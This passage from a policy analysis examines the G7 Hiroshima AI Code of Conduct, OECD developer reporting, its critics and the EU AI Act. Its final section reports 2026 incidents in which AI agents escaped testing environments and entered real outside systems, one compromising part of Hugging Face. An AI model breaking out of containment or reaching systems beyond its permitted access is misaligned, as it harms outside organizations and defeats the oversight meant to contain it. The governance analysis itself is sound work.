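- It acts in a way that is inconsistent with its report, or has knowingly given inaccurate information.

The OECD can establish the first three from its own records. Only the fourth concerns a developer's actual behaviour, and the OECD does not look for breaches of it. A journalist, researcher or employee would probably have to find the discrepancy and report it to the OECD. Even then, delisting "may" follow but is not required.

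There is no sign that the OECD has delisted any organization. All 25 reports from 2025 were still on its public online list at the end of November 2026, although nine of the organizations behind them had passed the 12-month limit without reporting again. These nine include SoftBank, Amazon, the Israeli developer AI21 and the German company KYP.ai. This does not quite prove that the OECD ignores its deadline, because it could remove a logo from the brand page and keep the old report in the archive. It may also have been lenient while it was replacing the questionnaire. The OECD said only that organizations were "invited" to update their reports annually when it announced the launch of version 2.0, which is softer than the "must" in its rules.

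### Who has reported

Nineteen organizations had published reports by the end of April 2025, and six more followed that year. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports that organizations had submitted under version 2.0 between June and September. Four more appeared in November, from small organizations in South Korea, the United States, Japan and France.

Of the 31, 16 came from organizations that had reported in 2025 and 15 from newcomers. France accounts for much of the growth. No French organization reported in 2025, but nine did in the October 2026 batch, more than from any other country, presumably partly because France held the G7 presidency. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. Japan had seven and the United States six. No organization listed as British or Italian reported in either year, although Italy led the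 G7 when the OECD designed the system. Google's report presumably covers DeepMind, its London laboratory.

One US entry in the OECD's list has no legible name in either 2025 or 2026. It is very probably Google, because CAIDP names Google among the reporters of April 2025 and every other American company it names has its own entry. The list of pledges has a similar gap where Google would appear alphabetically.

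The table shows ten of the larger companies that develop AI models.

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| SoftBank | Yes | Yes | No |
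| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Participation among the leading American developers is good, but Meta and xAI have never reported. Eligibility is unlikely to be the reason, since several other companies in the same country have reported. No Chinese organization appears in the list.

The pledges have so far been a poor guide to who reports. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it published a list of 56 organizations that had promised to report, including one unnamed entry. By 30 November, 21 of them had done so. The other 35 included Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral AI, the consultancy Capgemini, the online retailer Zalando and Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer that had reported in 2025. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported although they were not on the list.

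None of the 35 has strictly broken its promise, because the pledge had no fixed deadline and organizations can submit at any time. The OECD had encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review, but has since moved that date to 15 January 2027. A large company such as Amazon, which has already completed the longer questionnaire, could presumably complete the new one without much difficulty. Some of the small French companies may have had more urgent work.

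### What the reports contain

The OECD first analysed the answers in September 2025, using 20 of the reports. The resulting paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, found that many organizations were using more sophisticated methods to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Large technology companies tended to have more developed practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Provenance tools such as watermarks were still little used outside some large companies.

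The result on provenance is perhaps the most informative of these, because organizations had reason to present themselves well. If few of them claimed to use such tools in a voluntary public report, it is unlikely that many did. This also suggests that action 7 of the Code had changed little by then outside the biggest developers. The more favourable findings are harder to interpret, because a company with a large policy team can describe its testing in more detail than a small company can, even if its tests are no better.

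In November 2026 OECD staff began publishing early results from version 2.0. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* presents the 31 reports as evidence of how organizations turn commitments into practice. The tick-boxes make the answers easier to compare than those in the first set. But the questionnaire changed and 15 newcomers joined, so a difference between the 2025 and 2026 results may not reflect any change in what developers do.

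The most detailed figures so far are about agents. Twenty-six of the 31 organizations build or deploy them, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December. Some have a few internal research agents, while at least one has agent features across thousands of product releases. Of the 26:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying risks from what agents can do
- 16 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's life
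- 8 describe assessing the whole system as well as the model

The third figure is low given how much an agent's risks depend on how it is deployed. A model with access to a company's payment system and permission to act alone can do much more harm than the same model drafting emails for an employee to check, and a test of the model by itself might miss the difference. The eight organizations therefore look at the tools, data, memory and other systems that an agent can reach. This does not require a large staff. One very small company reports asking of each tool "what it could do without human action".

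The other 18 may assess some of these things without describing them, and some of the eight may do less than they report. But respondents to version 2.0 are asked directly about agents, so an omission is slightly stronger evidence of a missing practice than it would have been in 2025. Six organizations that build or deploy agents reported no specific practice for identifying the agents' risks, even though they knew their answers would be public.

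The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027. At the end of November, Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had about six weeks left to submit reports for that analysis.

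## Can a voluntary code hold AI developers to account?

The Code carries no fines, and nobody checks whether developers' reports are true. It can therefore make developers behave better only indirectly, through customers, investors, courts, journalists or the staff who prepare the reports. There is some evidence that it helps the staff, and rather less that it helps the other groups.

### The case for a voluntary code

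The most obvious advantage of a voluntary code is speed. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, nearly three years after the G7 issued the Code.

A voluntary text also lets governments that disagree about legislation agree on what a careful developer does. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the Code with the laws, bills and guidelines of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a large overlap with all five. In their view, the Code could be a common reference point and save companies from meeting the same demand in several forms.

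Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the Code as "soft law", meaning rules that have no legal force but still affect behaviour. Companies may follow such rules because they expect regulation later. Governments can copy them into national policy, as Japan did with the guiding principles in its AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. Courts may consider them in deciding whether a company is liable for harm, and contracts can refer to them. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic system could require the supplier to test it as action 1 describes, and could sue for breach of contract if the supplier skipped the tests. This is plausible, but Habuka and Socol de la Osa offer it as a general possibility and give no example of it happening with the Code.

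Some of the national rules in their comparison did not last. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, and President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI that same month. The Code survived both changes, which is a point in favour of a text that needs no legislation. But the G7 lost two of the more likely ways to make the Code's contents binding.

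Companies that work in many countries tend to stress the value of a common vocabulary. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that conflicting definitions of risk and transparency make compliance harder. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0 of the OECD's questionnaire and has an obvious interest in uniform rules, but the problem it describes is real. The Code has not yet solved it, since reporting companies still use words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses.

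That last observation comes from researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report. Most were Japanese companies and four were American. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, which describes the interviews, gives the best evidence that reporting has benefits inside companies. Many interviewees found preparing the report as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and settle who was responsible for what. The interviewees were also writing for quite different readers, including regulators, business customers, job-seeking students and their own employees.

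All 11 had volunteered to report, so they were likely to think it worthwhile, and the researchers did not interview companies that had declined. Still, this benefit does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. It is less clear whether it makes models safer, since a company can list who is responsible for testing and still test badly.

### The Brookings and CDT study

The fullest outside study came in January 2026 from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit. Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports then available and collected 110 survey responses. They also interviewed people who had helped design the system, civil society groups, and practitioners at major developers and deployers.

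The survey's respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. They were a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The survey therefore cannot show what share of AI companies know or like the reporting system. About half of the respondents were familiar with it but did not know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower in the wider industry, because people who follow AI policy mailing lists are among the most likely to have heard of it.

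The review of the reports themselves is stronger evidence, since anyone can repeat it. Bogen and colleagues found that:

- The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Their appendix lists 60 pages from Microsoft, 30 from OpenAI and 10 from Anthropic.
- Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models.
- Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting.
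- They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates or benchmark results.
- A third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later change or delete.

Some developers of foundation models had plenty to report but were vague about how their policies worked in practice and relied on documents they had already published. This was partly because many of the questionnaire's items were in effect yes-or-no questions, so an organization could say it did something without explaining how.

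Fewer than half of the seventeen organizations on the task force that helped design the system submitted a report, even though they knew the form best. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the incentives to take part need strengthening, which seems to understate the problem.

The study discloses that Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports. Joshua Meltzer, one of the authors, contributed as a Brookings fellow and had moved to Amazon Web Services by publication. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. A reader might slightly discount the study's more favourable judgements, such as its description of the system as a significant advance in international governance. Its criticism of large developers is easier to trust because it does not benefit the donors.

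### Four criticisms and the replies to them

**Nobody verifies the reports or punishes a false one.** Defenders can reply that employees, customers and journalists can check a published statement, and that penalties would drive volunteers away. Some evidence supports the second point. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft system for scoring reports at a meeting in June 2025, several participants objected strongly, even though a low score would have carried no penalty. They feared that rankings would discourage participation and encourage reporting for show.

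The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a public claim helps a journalist only if it is specific enough to be shown false, and claims in a report without figures seldom are. As a modest remedy, Bogen and colleagues propose that reports state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review, when, and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large customers consider the reports when choosing suppliers. If buyers read the reports, this would give developers a financial reason to follow the Code without any new law.

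**The wording is too vague.** Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code but write that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They would like the G7 to:

- agree on a glossary and on criteria for an advanced AI system, such as the amount of computation, the data, or the types of input and output
- list the common risks and sort systems by how much harm they could do
- adopt standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing incidents
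- establish common processes for certification, oversight and repeated audits
- set guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- extend the Code to deployers and users, and work out how to divide responsibility among them
- provide remedies for people harmed by AI, with quick and cheap ways to settle disputes

Defenders of the loose wording argue that it made agreement possible and let different kinds of organization take part. The Tokyo interviews support this, since the broad definition of advanced AI allowed companies working with small language models or open-weight systems to join. The argument was good in 2023, when the G7 had a few months to produce a text, but it is weaker for a text that the ministers called a living document.

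A voluntary code could easily include a glossary or a standard incident form, but not some of the other proposals. On remedies, for instance, Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof, so that an injured person would no longer have to prove that the AI system caused the damage. Only a legislature or a court can change who bears that burden.

**Readers cannot compare the reports.** Version 2.0 partly addresses this criticism. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues asked for a mix of structured and open questions and for clearer guidance for each role, and the OECD introduced both in May.

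Counting ticked boxes does not show how well organizations carry out a practice. Suppose two developers tick a box for red-teaming, but one hired outside specialists for two months and the other had three engineers spend an afternoon on it. Their written answers may reveal the difference, but only if the second developer is unusually frank. Quantitative measures, which the study also recommended, would reveal more. However, they might expose the companies with the weakest practices, and those companies can stop reporting.

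The G7 is a small group of rich countries. Its seven members produced about 26% of the world's GDP in 2023, according to a figure cited by Habuka and Socol de la Osa. They defend its role by arguing that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and that a group of democracies can build on shared values in a way that the United Nations cannot. This is a reasonable defence of a code for developers, although it leaves out China's developers and gives little voice to the many countries that only use the systems.

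The Friends Group has widened political support for the Hiroshima Process, but in January 2026 organizations in some of its member countries could not use the reporting system. An organization could report only if it was based in an OECD member, a GPAI member or a jurisdiction that adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation, which contains its AI Principles. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries that did not meet this condition: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. They were unsure about the three EU members on the list, because the EU's own adherence might be enough.

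Version 2.0 kept a jurisdiction test, so the gap has probably not closed, although individual countries can become eligible by adhering to the Recommendation. The study proposes admitting every Friends Group member.

### The Code beside the EU AI Act

Among G7 members, the EU has the closest binding counterpart to the Code. Its rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, require technical documentation and a summary of training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The EU's own Code of Practice explains how to comply. Providers may show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

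Most of these subjects also appear in the G7's Code, but the EU's text is more exact. Action 5 calls for risk policies and staff training, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) has a provider allocate four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people responsible must also have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could ask a company who holds each responsibility and expect a name, but would have much less to ask about under action 5.

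The French AI safety centre CeSIA measured the overlap in June 2026. It found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements covered by the EU regime, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially. These figures imply that about 46% of all the questions align, so the two regimes overlap much more in subject than in the information they collect.

Ségerie and Salter (2026), in *Bridging frameworks*, present the result as good news for companies that already comply with EU law, because they can reuse the same evidence in an OECD report. A company that has only completed the OECD questionnaire benefits less. It has made a start on its EU paperwork, but the mapping does not make its report proof of compliance. The report does add publicity, since anyone can read it, whereas much of what companies prepare under the EU AI Act is for the regulator.

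Only the Act can compel a developer to do anything. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, began by sending requests for information, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed on 29 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

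The Commission may also want rules that reach beyond Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Brussels is interested in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. Such a deal would have limited use without the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments, as Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

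Under action 1 of the Code, developers should test in "secure environments". The G7 does not define the phrase, but an environment connected to the internet by mistake is not secure in any ordinary sense, so Anthropic fell short of the Code in these tests. Anthropic did better on action 4, which covers sharing information about incidents, because it published accounts of what had happened. Action 4 is so loosely worded that it is hard to say what more the Code required. Companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), and the Code is designed to work that way.

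The OECD could penalise Anthropic over these incidents only if the company's conduct did not match its report, and the only penalty would be removal from the brand page, if Anthropic was listed there. Otherwise, Anthropic need not update its report until the next annual one. Bogen and colleagues had suggested that a major incident should prompt an update, and these incidents are a good example of why.

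The AI Office had more options because it could demand information that companies had not volunteered. In October it sent requests to Anthropic and OpenAI about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

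The Act may not cover these events. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so Huxiu's commentary argues that a model still in internal testing may fall outside the Act's main duties. The exclusion should matter less if the developer had already released the model it was testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think OpenAI's July incident, in which its models compromised part of the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

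| | The Code and the OECD reporting system | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a model still in testing? | Yes | Disputed |
| Must the developer report an incident? | No, but it should share information | Yes, if the incident is "serious" |
| Who can ask for more information? | The OECD, about the developer's report | The AI Office, with legal force |
| Can an authority examine the model? | No | Yes |
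| What is the worst penalty? | Removal from the OECD's brand page | A recall or a fine |

A legal duty to report leaves companies some discretion too. They must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes another OpenAI incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

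Neither instrument provides compensation for the organizations whose systems the models entered. Those organizations would have to negotiate with the developer or sue. A court could then look to the Code for what a careful developer does, which is one of the uses Habuka and Socol de la Osa had in mind.
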